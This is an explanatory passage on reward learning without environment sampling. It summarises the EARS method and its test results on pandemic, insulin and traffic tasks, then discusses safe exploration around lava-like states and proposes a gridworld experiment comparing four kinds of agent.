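*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that learns a reward function without visiting states or using a model of the environment. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of features that matter. For pandemic policy, these might include the number of critical cases and the strictness of the lockdown. An imagined trajectory is a set of totals for these features, drawn at random from plausible ranges. EARS picks pairs of trajectories that differ in at most two features, and in one version it chooses those pairs on which an ensemble of ten reward models disagrees most.

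In a gridworld, a person might be asked whether a six-step path through one lava cell is better than a twelve-step path through none. The answer helps determine how bad lava is, and no one needs to touch lava or have a map to get it. The agent still has to learn where the lava is from a simulator, a sensor or experience.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran tests on pandemic policy, insulin doses and motorway traffic, checking how well each learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories. On the two insulin tasks the rank correlations were 0.74 and 0.71, meaning the rewards ordered about 87% and 86% of pairs correctly. EARS also matched or outperformed methods that learned from real trajectories with similar numbers of labels.

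The language models' list of features was essential. When the system drew imagined trajectories from the raw observations instead, the two insulin correlations fell to 0.44 and 0.07. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare this to the television that traps a curious agent, because the ensemble disagreed most about measurements that had nothing to do with the goal. However, if the list omits a feature that matters, the imagined trajectories will not vary it, so the questions will not reveal the omission.

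In the tests just described, the labels came from a function that the experimenters had fitted to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring, which may have inflated the results. In other tests a language model gave the labels, and no test used human answers. Many of the imagined totals may be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge them sensibly.

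### Who has to go near the lava

These methods show that an agent can learn what people think of a state without entering it. It is less clear whether anyone has to go near the state. ReQueST's environment model is learned from recordings, so the clips it generates are least reliable just beyond the states those recordings cover. Rahtz and colleagues needed no recordings of falls, but their contractors had walked close to the edge. Researchers also differ over whether disagreement among reward models is a good way to choose what to simulate. It was one of ReQueST's four rules, and Leike and Reddy found that how useful each rule was depended on the task and the amount of data. Kazantzidis and colleagues rely on a person's judgement instead.

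An agent can avoid part of the conflict between bonuses and penalties by exploring in one phase and being cautious in another. *UBP2* contrasts RUNE with MOPO, a method that learns from recorded data and subtracts a penalty where its model of the environment is uncertain. If a trustworthy simulator exists, an agent could use it to seek out states where the reward models disagree, while avoiding those where the simulator is unreliable, and then apply a caution penalty when it acts in the real environment. Without such a simulator, the conflict remains.

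A gridworld experiment could compare four agents: one with an exploration bonus, one with a caution penalty, one that learns from invented clips and one that asks questions during the task. Each would get the same number of human answers and real steps, including the steps people take to make recordings. The experimenter would count every fall into lava, by a person or an agent, from the first recording onwards. Lava would end the episode in half of the runs and the whole run in the other half. Ruling out a 1% chance of a fall per run with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a fall, which is feasible in a gridworld if many runs reuse the same human labels.

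The recordings should also vary, with some reaching the cell beside the lava and others stopping several cells short. If the agent trained on invented clips avoids lava and still finds the goal with both kinds, neither the agent nor a person needs to approach an unfamiliar state to learn about it. If it succeeds only with recordings that reach the lava's edge, either the agent or a person who knows the way has to go that far. If the agent with the bonus finds better goals wherever lava ends only one episode, avoiding unfamiliar states means missing those goals, which is justified only when mistakes are permanent.
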